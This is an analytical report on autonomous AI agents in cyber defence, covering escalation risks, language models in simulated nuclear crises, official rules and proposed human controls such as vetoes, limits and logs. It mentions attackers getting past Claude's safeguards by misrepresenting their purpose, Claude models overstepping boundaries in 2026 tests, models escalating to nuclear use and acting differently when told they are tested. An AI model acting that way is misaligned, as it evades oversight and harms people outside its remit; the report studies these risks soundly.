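In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. His post starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Martin (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

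An attack either works or does not, so an attacker usually gets a clear signal of success, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defence often has no clear state of success, which is also a problem for simulator designers when they choose a reward. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender acts on systems that people are using. A patch that takes down remote access can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

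Chismon says defenders can begin by using AI for low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports, and judge further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reach is a useful addition to Ghanem's criteria, since the CrowdStrike update would have been a minor fault if it had reached only ten machines. Chismon still regards safe autonomous response as an unsolved problem, though the NCSC is developing its own system, Cyber Shield.

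The NCSC has also been more hopeful. In an earlier post, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces, the NCSC and AISI argued that AI could help defenders keep an advantage by strengthening systems, improving detection and automating response. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that in June 2026 Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, described AI finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken weeks or months to discover.

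Finding flaws avoids much of the difficulty Chismon describes because it can be done without touching a live system. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. People could check each fix before it affected anyone's work. The argument about limits therefore applies much more strongly to responding during an attack than to preparing for one.

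Another reply is that organisations can change the limits themselves. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, told the news outlet Axios that security programmes need a new chain of command and that companies should treat cyber defence as an operational problem instead of leaving it to the IT department. For example, an organisation could decide before an attack which servers an agent may disconnect and who answers for the result. That would remove some delay, but the agent would still have to determine whether a particular disconnection was right.

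The 2025 espionage campaign also weakens the contrast with attackers. Its operators had people approve the important steps, and they could not trust the AI's reports of success without checking them. Chismon still seems right about the main asymmetry. The operators could let the AI fail against most of their roughly 30 targets and still consider the campaign a success, but a hospital cannot accept a defender that is wrong about most of its servers.

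### No record of two learners on a live network

A search of the public record found no case of an attacking agent and a defending agent learning from each other on a live network. The NCSC describes attack frameworks that change course after a failure, and some deployed defensive products keep updating their model of normal traffic. Such frameworks have very likely encountered such products already.

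A slower form of co-adaptation has taken place with people in charge. The operators of the espionage campaign got past Claude's training by misrepresenting the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned their accounts, improved its software for detecting misuse and began developing earlier warning systems. Attackers will probably adjust in turn. This process runs over weeks or months, and staff can review each change before it takes effect.

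Incident reports would rarely reveal faster co-adaptation, because most describe only one side. Anthropic's account of the campaign describes what the AI did, but not which defences the targets had or whether any of them responded automatically, so a reader cannot tell whether the failed intrusions were stopped by a good defender or just a patched server. To establish co-adaptation, an investigator would need timestamped records from both sides, the version of each agent, and proof that one changed in response to the other. Victims have legal and commercial reasons to keep such records private.

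Even cooperative companies disclose incidents unevenly. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report on its intrusion with OpenAI's update, which had seven bullet points and a promise of more. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, and it later scanned about 481 million transcripts to look for others.

The public record is also skewed towards attacks that somebody could see. The organisations in Anthropic's July report learned of the intrusions only because the attacker's developer had kept logs and searched them. A criminal who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no logs with a developer, so the attack goes unrecorded if the victim doesn't notice it.

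## Escalation in past crises, wargames and expert analysis

No publicly documented exchange between attacking and defending agents has led to a clash between states. The concern that this could happen rests on indirect evidence from past state hacking, exercises with human players, a stock market crash, and simulated crises in which language models made the decisions.

People in this debate use "escalation" for at least three things:

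- Technical escalation, in which the red and blue agents act faster or more drastically inside one network. The intruder tries more machines, for example, and the defender isolates more of them.
- Overreach, in which a defence acts on networks its owner does not control, for instance by disabling a foreign server that seems to be the source of an attack.
- Political escalation, in which a dispute between states gets worse, perhaps through sanctions, sabotage or armed force.

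Each can happen without the others. The machines in DARPA's 2016 final attacked one another for nine hours without affecting any outside computer. Governments can also quarrel over a slow espionage campaign that no automated defence detected.

### From a faster exchange to a conflict between states

For technical escalation to cause political escalation, four things have to happen:

1. States or companies let software respond to attacks without waiting for a person.
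2. Some of that software acts outside its owner's network.
3. Some of those actions hit the wrong target or do more damage than anyone intended.
4. A government takes the damage for a deliberate attack and answers with something worse before anyone can explain.

Competition creates pressure to remove people from the decision. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that a rival willing to drop human approval would act at machine speed while others could not. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promises to adopt agentic AI for "network defense and disruption". But there is better evidence for this pressure than for its effects, since even the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign kept people in the loop.

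Whether an exchange grows depends on how many hostile actions each one provokes, not on speed alone. If each hostile action by one side provokes $r$ by the other on average, and each of those provokes $s$ in return, one initial action has become $(rs)^n$ after $n$ rounds. Ten rounds multiply the number of hostile actions almost sevenfold if $r$ and $s$ are both 1.1, and shrink it to about an eighth if both are 0.9. Faster agents shorten the rounds without changing $r$ or $s$. But at five seconds a round, ten rounds take 50 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to step in while the exchange is still small.

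Isolating a machine usually takes options away from an intruder, so ordinary containment should tend to limit escalation. Striking back is more likely to escalate the conflict because it gives the other side something new to respond to. But the defenders in the simulators cannot strike back, because none of their actions reach outside their own network.

An agent therefore overreaches only if its owner permits it or if it misjudges the boundary, as several Claude models did in 2026. Some owners may soon permit it. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, describes a new US programme under which private firms could run cyber operations on the government's behalf. The programme's founding memo does not exclude AI agents. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that regulation lacks safeguards for automatic defences whose effects may cross borders.

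### MonsterMind and the problem of attribution

The best-known allegation that a cyber defence was designed to overreach comes from Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In an interview with James Bamford, published in Wired in August 2014, Snowden described a program called MonsterMind that would search internet traffic for the beginnings of a foreign attack and block it automatically. According to a passage of the interview that Statewatch reproduces, such programs had existed for decades, but MonsterMind would also retaliate without human involvement. The Moscow Times' *Snowden* (2014) reports that the program finally led Snowden to take the documents.

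Accounts of MonsterMind's status differ. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) quotes Bamford's description of it as "in the works". Zetter (2014), in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, also described it as under development. Weaver (2014), in *Snowden reveals secret NSA cyberwarfare program*, wrote as though the NSA already had it. The allegation rests on Snowden's word, and no public evidence shows that the NSA ever switched on such a system.

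Snowden's main objection was that an automatic system could blame the wrong country. Attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent third countries, and they can fake its origin. In the example Weaver quotes, somebody in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia. Snowden then asked what would happen if the United States shot back at a Russian hospital. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described the risk as accidentally starting a war.

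Misattribution does much less harm if the system can only block traffic. A mistaken block would cut off some Russian traffic until staff lifted it, whereas a mistaken counterattack could damage equipment that the United States could not repair. An automatic counterattack would also give a third party a way to set two rivals against each other.

A cyber strike can hit its intended target and still have unintended effects. *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (Fischerkeller, 2022) summarises three reasons that the scholars Henry Farrell and Charles Glaser give. The target may be too complex for planners to foresee what disrupting it will do. The effects may spread through connected networks, or hit a network that soldiers and civilians share. Physical damage may also cascade, for example if the computers that control a small local power grid are connected to a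 much larger one.

Fischerkeller distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. In inadvertent escalation, one side deliberately does something it considers harmless, but the other side sees it as a serious step. In accidental escalation, the action has direct effects that the people who ordered it did not intend. The second definition is harder to apply to an autonomous agent, because it may act without anyone having ordered the particular action. An official might have approved the agent months earlier, and a rival government would have to decide whether that approval amounts to intent.

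Both kinds of mistake are more dangerous in a militarised crisis, when governments already think war is likely, have something important at stake and feel they must act quickly. Fischerkeller argues that events a government would normally treat as accidents will look suspicious in a crisis. Conventional and nuclear forces increasingly share satellites and communications networks, so an intrusion aimed at conventional systems could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike. The government might have little time to find out, because a land-based missile takes only about 25 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States.

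The whole chain is much less likely than any single step in it. If each of the four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, about 6 per cent of incidents would complete the chain, and in peacetime the last step is probably far less likely than even. However, a rare outcome becomes more likely as the number of incidents grows. If there were 1,000 incidents a year, each with a one in 10,000 risk of leading to a serious clash, the chance of at least one clash that year would be about 10 per cent.

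### What the record of restraint covers

Most research on state hacking finds that it seldom leads to more serious conflict. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), by the political scientists Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, goes further and argues that cyber operations give governments a way out of a crisis. In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down a US drone and the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes.

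Jensen and Valeriano also worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents proposed a strategy for a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers with a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident had triggered the crisis and whether respondents could choose cyber responses. They conclude that even people from countries with more escalatory attitudes tend not to choose military force when they have a cyber option.

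Human players also showed restraint in exercises. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which military officers and university students played China and the United States in a dispute over the South China Sea. Players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Those on the Chinese side often used cyber espionage to work out what the US side intended, which may have made misunderstandings less likely.

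The US Naval War College ran larger games between 2011 and 2016 with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six games, players launched offensive cyber operations only after attacking with conventional weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who analysed the games, found that players repeatedly said they waited because cyberattacks might lead to nuclear war.

Jensen and Valeriano, writing for the Atlantic Council, cite these games as evidence that officials are reluctant to escalate. Fischerkeller cites them as evidence that officials regard cyberattacks in a crisis as highly escalatory, which makes such attacks a poor way out. The two readings are compatible, since players may have held back because they thought escalating was dangerous. If so, their restraint is little evidence of what would happen if a person or a program escalated anyway.

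Fischerkeller mainly objects that no two nuclear-armed equals have ever used cyber operations against each other during a militarised crisis, so the restraint seen in everyday competition may not carry over. A version of the essay from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, adds that the surveys and simulations were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis, so claims that they do are extrapolations. The objection seems right about the survey, since members of the public were choosing for an imaginary country and had nothing to lose.

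Russia's invasion of Ukraine provides only limited evidence about whether cyberattacks cause escalation. Lonergan (2022) argues in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that the negligible role of cyberattacks in the war should surprise nobody. But if neither side relied on them much, the war is not evidence of what heavy use would do, and a country already under invasion has little room to escalate further.

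The record is also fairly short. One dataset lists 272 major cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, more than half of them espionage, which governments expect of each other. Even if none of the 272 had led to armed conflict, the true rate could be about 1 per cent. People planned and ran nearly all of these operations, so automated ones might differ.

### Whether restraint depended on people who could stop

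Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* discusses this last possibility. It presents a 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on what the institute calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. These would be attacking systems that run whole campaigns without people and could do, at a minimum, what now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars.

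The institute's researchers attribute past restraint partly to careful calibration, since human operators were in charge and states could pause, redirect or abort an operation. They worry about accidents with autonomous agents, which would attack military systems more often and fail in ways people understand less well. An operation might spread too far, or seem to threaten nuclear command systems, and cause a crisis before anyone could clarify what had happened. The researchers do not expect autonomous agents to make states deliberately choose war more often.

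In June 2017, Russia released NotPetya, a destructive program, against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including Russian ones, and caused billions of dollars of damage. Its creators could not call it back, yet no government treated it as a reason for war. Restraint must therefore have depended on something besides the attackers' ability to abort the attack, such as the victims' fear of a wider war.

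Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack, and there was no military crisis between Russia and NATO when it happened. NotPetya is therefore evidence that governments can tolerate a runaway attack when they have months to consider it, but not of how they would respond if they had an hour to decide and troops were already moving.

An automatic counterattack would remove a different safeguard, the hesitation of the people who would otherwise have ordered it. Officials in the Naval War College games could use offensive cyber operations but mostly chose to wait. A system like MonsterMind would counterattack without waiting for officials to decide. Whether a blue agent has permission to act abroad probably matters more than the ability to abort.

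Reversible actions are not necessarily safe in a crisis either. US military doctrine suggests that effects that friendly forces can undo may be less likely to provoke retaliation, but Fischerkeller calls this a dangerous presumption. The side that suffers the effect may not know or believe that it is reversible. Ghanem's and Chismon's test of reversibility works well inside an organisation's own network, where the people affected can ask what happened, but a foreign government whose radar network has just stopped working is much less able to do so.

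### The flash crash of May 2010

Paul Scharre, a US defence analyst, has used the phrase "flash war" for a runaway exchange between autonomous weapons. The analogy is to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close.

US regulators later found that, at 2.32 that afternoon, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. If volume rose from 50,000 to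 100,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program's target would rise from 4,500 to 9,000.

In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Each program was following its own rule, so none had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Deception may also have contributed. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that day and on many others. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing fake orders.

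At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

The pause worked because every order for that contract went through one exchange, whose rules all the traders had accepted. It stopped everyone at once, so nobody could gain by trading while others waited. The cancellations then undid some of the damage. Rival states have no equivalent of that exchange. A government that halted its agents could not easily check that its opponent had done the same, especially if some of the opponent's agents were hidden in its networks. The side that stopped first might put itself at a disadvantage, and neither side could undo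 the theft of a secret or the destruction of a machine.

The United States and Russia extended one of their hotlines to cyber incidents in 2013, although the Kremlin said in November 2024 that the two countries' crisis hotline was not in use. The people using a hotline would still have to find out what their software was doing and stop it. A government can build a pause into its own agents without anyone else's agreement, but this protects against a runaway exchange only to the extent that the government's own actions were driving it.

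The analogy probably exaggerates the danger in one respect. The trading programs affected one another through a single price that all of them could see and move. Blue agents on different networks share no such signal, and most of their actions cut connections. A "flash war" would require agents whose replies reach the opponent and provoke more replies. Such agents would be much closer to MonsterMind than to the defenders in the simulators.

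### Language models in simulated crises

Governments could also use AI to advise the people who decide how to respond to an attack. The best-known early test came in 2024, when Rivera and colleagues let language models run fictional countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design. In each game, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Games began in a neutral world, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. Each action had a score, from −2 for peace talks and similar steps to 60 for nuclear escalation.

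All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that arms races emerged even from a neutral start. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

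Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tried simple ways to reduce escalation. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One model and ten runs per setting are weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly as the countries still escalated somewhat under every setting. But the size of the effect shows that how much a model escalates depends heavily on how people set it up.

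Newer models are not necessarily more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously, announcing an action and then taking either that action or a different one. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of nuclear escalation.

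| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

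Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to simulating an automatic system misfiring during a crisis. It suggests that an accident does the most harm when the two sides are already close to full war.

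Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use than Payne did. They gave eight models single multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, and either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. The difference from Payne's results probably comes largely from the format, since Payne's models played many turns against an opponent they were trying to beat.

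The same model often gave different advice when asked again. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the model might give the opposite advice the next time.

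Safety tests of such advisers may also be too reassuring if the models are told what is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when one added sentence told the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included.

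None of these experiments asked a model to defend a network. Rivera and colleagues came closest. One of their three scenarios began with a cyberattack, and the models could launch cyberattacks themselves, but they were running countries. Jensen and colleagues offered only conventional and nuclear options, and Chupilkin asked about full-scale war. A direct test would give two teams of officials automated defences that could act abroad in some games but only at home in others. Researchers could compare how often the officials escalated and how long they took to realise that a machine had acted without an order from the rival government.

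## Official rules and proposed means of human control

None of the main US and British documents published so far appears to set binding requirements specifically for an agent that defends its owner's network. Some set rules for autonomous weapons or for tools that attack, and others give advice that organisations may ignore.

### Which documents are binding

The US military's best-known rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. According to the Department of Defense, the 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology behind a weapon's AI.

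Anyone supervising a cyber defence agent would want the same, but the directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. The Department of Defense put them first on the list of exclusions, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March that they are excluded.

Officials can make the directive sound broader than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cites it as evidence that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. It is not evidence of this for cyber agents, and the phrase "appropriate levels" also allows weapons that people only watch.

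CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the text within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. Dropping the cyber exclusion would probably not extend the text to agents that only defend a network, because the 2023 version separately excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

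More broadly, NSPM-11 also requires that AI be steerable and controllable, and that contracts stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval (Small Wars Journal, 2026). This leaves the decision to switch off a defence agent with the government, but a vendor that discovered a faulty update might lose time getting permission to withdraw it. In 2024, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw a faulty update even though it didn't need permission. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that two federal bodies must also write a policy for AI in national security systems. Rules for cyber defence agents would probably fit better in that policy than in a weapons directive.

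The most detailed binding rule concerns attack. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), issued by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), took effect on 15 July. It covers the military's tools for cyber attack and exploitation, including any code whose decision logic causes an attack effect, whether or not that logic uses AI. This definition would include a program that disabled a foreign server, but apparently not one that only isolates machines on its owner's network.

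Before finalising a test plan, testers must assess whether a tool could affect critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems. They then work through more than 20 considerations, such as collateral damage and how easily somebody could reuse the tool without permission. In an emergency, commanders may waive some tests but never all, and staff must complete the skipped tests later. A commander can request a waiver of unlimited length, but the head of US Cyber Command decides how long it lasts. Attack agents could therefore enter service with less testing during a war, when opponents are probably changing fastest.

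The other documents give advice or state aims. Cyber agencies in five countries wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security* lists the countries as the UK, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. An NCSC summary in New Business advises organisations to start small, use agents only for low-risk tasks and apply established security controls from the outset.

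Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* that the NCSC also considers an agent unready for deployment if people cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. Taken literally, that standard would exclude most defenders trained by reinforcement learning, because nobody can readily interpret their weights. DIGIT reports that for higher-risk uses the NCSC recommends human oversight alongside technically enforced controls, with named people or groups responsible for the agent.

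| Document | Force | Application to an agent defending its owner's network |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binding within the US military | Excluded |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Binding on US agencies | General demands for controllable AI |
| US rule on testing cyber tools (July 2026) | Binding within the US military | Apparently none, unless the agent attacks |
| White House cyber strategy (March 2026) | Statement of aims | Promises to adopt agentic AI |
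| Five-country guidance (2026) | Advice | Low-risk tasks only |
| NCSC advice on agents (2026) | Advice | Human oversight and technical limits for higher-risk uses |

### Cyber Shield

Britain's own plans go well beyond low-risk tasks. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) reported in May that GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, hoped to have the system running within five years. The NCSC published a fuller outline of the system, called Cyber Shield, on 7 July, but gave no timetable. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, red agents would probe critical infrastructure for weaknesses while blue agents defended it in real time, and the organisations that own the infrastructure would control both.

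Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, lists six functions that the system would need:

1. AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use with confidence on live systems at scale.
2. Federated agents, which belong to separate organisations but can communicate securely and take part in national operations.
3. Agents that find and fix vulnerabilities faster than people could.
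4. Real-time sharing of information, so that a detection in one organisation helps others contain the same attacker.
5. Automated scanning of important British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses.
6. Automated responses across the whole country, such as blocking malicious domains.

The fifth function already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing does not. The NCSC acknowledges that some functions need significant research progress. It has since added a chapter on AI to its published book of research problems.

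Mistakes would do more damage at national scale. If one organisation's agent mistook a harmless domain for a malicious one, the fourth function could pass on the error and the sixth could block the domain nationwide. The outline leaves open what happens when a national order conflicts with a local limit. A hospital, for example, would need to know before an attack whether it could refuse an order to disconnect a server. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that owners, government bodies or regulators might set the agents' parameters.

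With paired agents, reviewers could use the friendly red agent to test each new blue agent before deployment. The value of this test would depend on how closely the red agent resembled real attackers. If the two agents kept training only against each other, they might repeat the cycles seen in the two-channel game, and the blue agent might still miss an attacker who used a different method.

Most published critics support the aim but doubt it will be achieved in practice. In Computer Weekly, Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio argues that old equipment and slow patching will keep many organisations from defending at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks who will act on what the scanners find. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse points out that organisations breached today usually have weak passwords or badly configured systems, which an agent looking for technical flaws might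 not flag. All three work for companies that sell security products or services, but Jepson's point matches the NCSC's finding that attackers are using familiar weaknesses.

CPO Magazine expects detection to come first and automated containment of breaches much later. That order would let supervisors check the agents' findings for a year or two before allowing the agents to change anything.

### Seven means of control and how far anyone has tested them

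Researchers and agencies propose broadly the same ways to control an agent. For each one, the table gives the closest published test we found against an attacker that adapts.

| Means of control | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Approval before each action | None. In Aref and colleagues' game, people faced a learning attacker but chose every move themselves |
| Monitoring with a veto | Balassone and colleagues' 15-minute matches, in which operators could redirect the agents |
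| Limits set in advance | Chen and Zhou's simulated cap on the risk of jamming |
| Reversible actions | None |
| Stopping and restoring | None |
| Logs | None |
| Retesting after each change | *Trident*, which attacked finished defenders but did not follow a routine of repeated retests |

In human-in-the-loop control, a person approves an agent's actions before it takes them. Dotterrer and colleagues say the difficulty is deciding how often to check, because checking every action wastes the agent's speed and checking too rarely lets errors build up unseen. They suggest that agents could flag low-confidence decisions.

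Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and flags those it is uncertain about, normally 5 per cent. A reviewer then gets 30 decisions an hour, the most one person can check at two minutes each. If a new kind of attack makes the agent uncertain about 20 per cent of its actions, the reviewer gets 120 decisions an hour and the backlog grows by 90 an hour. If the attack instead makes the agent wrong without making it less confident, the reviewer still gets 30 decisions an hour and no warning. The second case is worse, and it is a real possibility because the agent's confidence scores are based on experience with older attackers.

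Human approval isn't always safer. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a human in the loop. They add that agents may avoid some of the errors people make under stress.

With a veto, the agent announces an action, waits, and proceeds unless somebody objects. At 600 actions an hour and a wait of 30 seconds, five actions are always pending, and a lone supervisor has six seconds to review each one. A longer wait would leave more actions pending without giving the supervisor more time for each, and it would give the attacker more time. Restricting the veto to the rare actions that do serious harm works better, as long as the list of those actions stays correct as the network and the attacks change.

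### Limits and reversible actions

Limits set in advance work without a supervisor having to react. An organisation might forbid the agent to touch certain servers, or let it isolate at most three machines an hour. The hourly limit holds whatever the attacker does and however the agent retrains, so false isolations can affect at most 72 machines a day. However, the limit may become too low as the attacker and the agent adapt to each other. If an intruder took over ten machines an hour, a limit of three would leave most of them connected, and staff would come under pressure to raise it in the middle of an attack.

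Limits on an agent work only as well as they are enforced. DIGIT reports that the NCSC warns against relying on written instructions alone and notes that important ones may need repeating. The Claude models that reached real companies during tests in 2026 also had written instructions.

Dotterrer and colleagues recommend the "Agents Rule of Two", a guideline against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the power to take consequential actions in one agent. A network defender normally has all three, since it reads internal records, processes text that attackers may have written, and can disconnect machines. An organisation could divide the work, so that one agent reads raw logs and another acts on its alerts. The second agent would never see the attacker's text, although a misleading alert could still cause a wrong response.

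Kott and colleagues' design for NATO allows an agent to take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it runs and only under rules of engagement. These limits would prevent most overreach even if jamming cut the agent off from its base. But Kott and colleagues also consider an agent that changes its own goals and policies as it learns, so the limits would have to be kept somewhere the agent's learning could not alter them.

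Chen and Zhou's cap has the best evidence of any limit here, because it held in simulation against jammers that predicted the sender's next move. But it relied on accurate estimates of the jammer's behaviour, and no one has published a test of a comparable cap on a computer network against an intruder that learns.

Reversible actions limit how long a mistake lasts. A common design is a block that expires unless a person renews it. Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's 600 hourly actions are wrong blocks. If each lasts an hour, about 12 are in force at any moment, compared with about two if each expires after ten minutes. If a change in the attacker's methods doubles the error rate, both figures double. A short expiry limits the harm but cannot undo what happened while a machine was cut off. It also readmits real intruders sooner unless people or software renew many more of the correct blocks.

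### Stopping, restoring and keeping records

A stop control turns off the agent or takes away its permissions. Supervisors then need a replacement, such as a fixed playbook or an on-call team, or the network has no active defence. An intruder already inside keeps whatever access the agent had not yet removed.

Against a learning attacker, an earlier version of the agent may be the worst one to restore, even if it seems safe because people have already approved it. In the two-channel game, the jammer's preference at any moment on the loop matches the sender's preference a quarter of a loop earlier. On the loop of radius 0.4, a supervisor who restored the sender's policy from that earlier time would get an average of 34 per cent of messages through just after the switch, compared with 50 per cent for an even split between channels.

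Real attackers will not follow such a neat pattern, but they may well have prepared for a version of the agent that ran for months. An organisation should therefore test its fallback against recent attacks as often as it tests the current agent. A simple fallback with few powers may be better than the previous learned policy.

Logs let people work out afterwards what happened and who was responsible. For a learning agent, a useful log has to include the exact version that acted, what it observed and which limits applied. Saving each version is easy when a new one arrives once a month. But an agent that acts every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day, and if it also learned at every step, each decision would come from a different version. Saving a complete copy of a model with 14 billion parameters each time, at two bytes per parameter, would take more than 480 terabytes a day. Recording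 only the changes would take less storage, but investigators would have to rebuild any version they wanted to examine.

Even a perfect log of the agent's conduct covers only the defender's side. Investigators may be unable to tell whether a bad decision came from a fault in the agent or from evidence the attacker had arranged, unless other systems recorded the same events independently.

### Retesting after each change

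The July 2026 US rule contains the most detailed official procedure for retesting, although it applies to attack tools. Developers must tell the officials in charge about modifications and other changes, such as those in the target's environment. They should then assess the risk and recommend whether to retest. The Department of War also requires independent evaluators to document the conditions in which a tool would fail, and to keep evaluating it with data from real use.

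The rule covers both sides of co-adaptation, because either a new version of the tool or a change by the adversary can prompt a review. A similar rule for defence agents would be a good start. But each part of the military sets its own guidance on which changes require a retest, and the rule sets no threshold for software that changes continuously.

Retesting a defender after each retraining need not add much delay. Suppose an organisation retrains its defender every week on the latest attacks, with three days for training and two for testing. The newest attacks in the training data would be between five and 12 days old while that version is in use. Without testing, they would be between three and ten days old. Retraining more often would make a bigger difference, but it would also give reviewers more versions to approve.

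Rare errors are harder to rule out. If an agent completes 299 independent tests without a serious mistake, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below 1 per cent. At 20 minutes per simulated attack, that takes about 100 hours on a single copy of the network. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 tests without a serious mistake, or nearly 14 months. Running many copies in parallel would shorten this, and few organisations could repeat the tests every week without doing so.

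Those figures also apply only to attackers like the ones in the tests. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which researchers tuned attacks to 12 recently published defences for language models and got past them with success rates above 90 per cent. Together with *Trident*'s results on CAGE defenders, this is good evidence that a retest needs an attacker that looks for weaknesses in the version under review, since repeating earlier attacks would mostly confirm that the agent can still handle those.

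### The West Point argument

Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argue that better controls alone will not be enough. They describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's means of using them responsibly. In their account, four problems feed one another:

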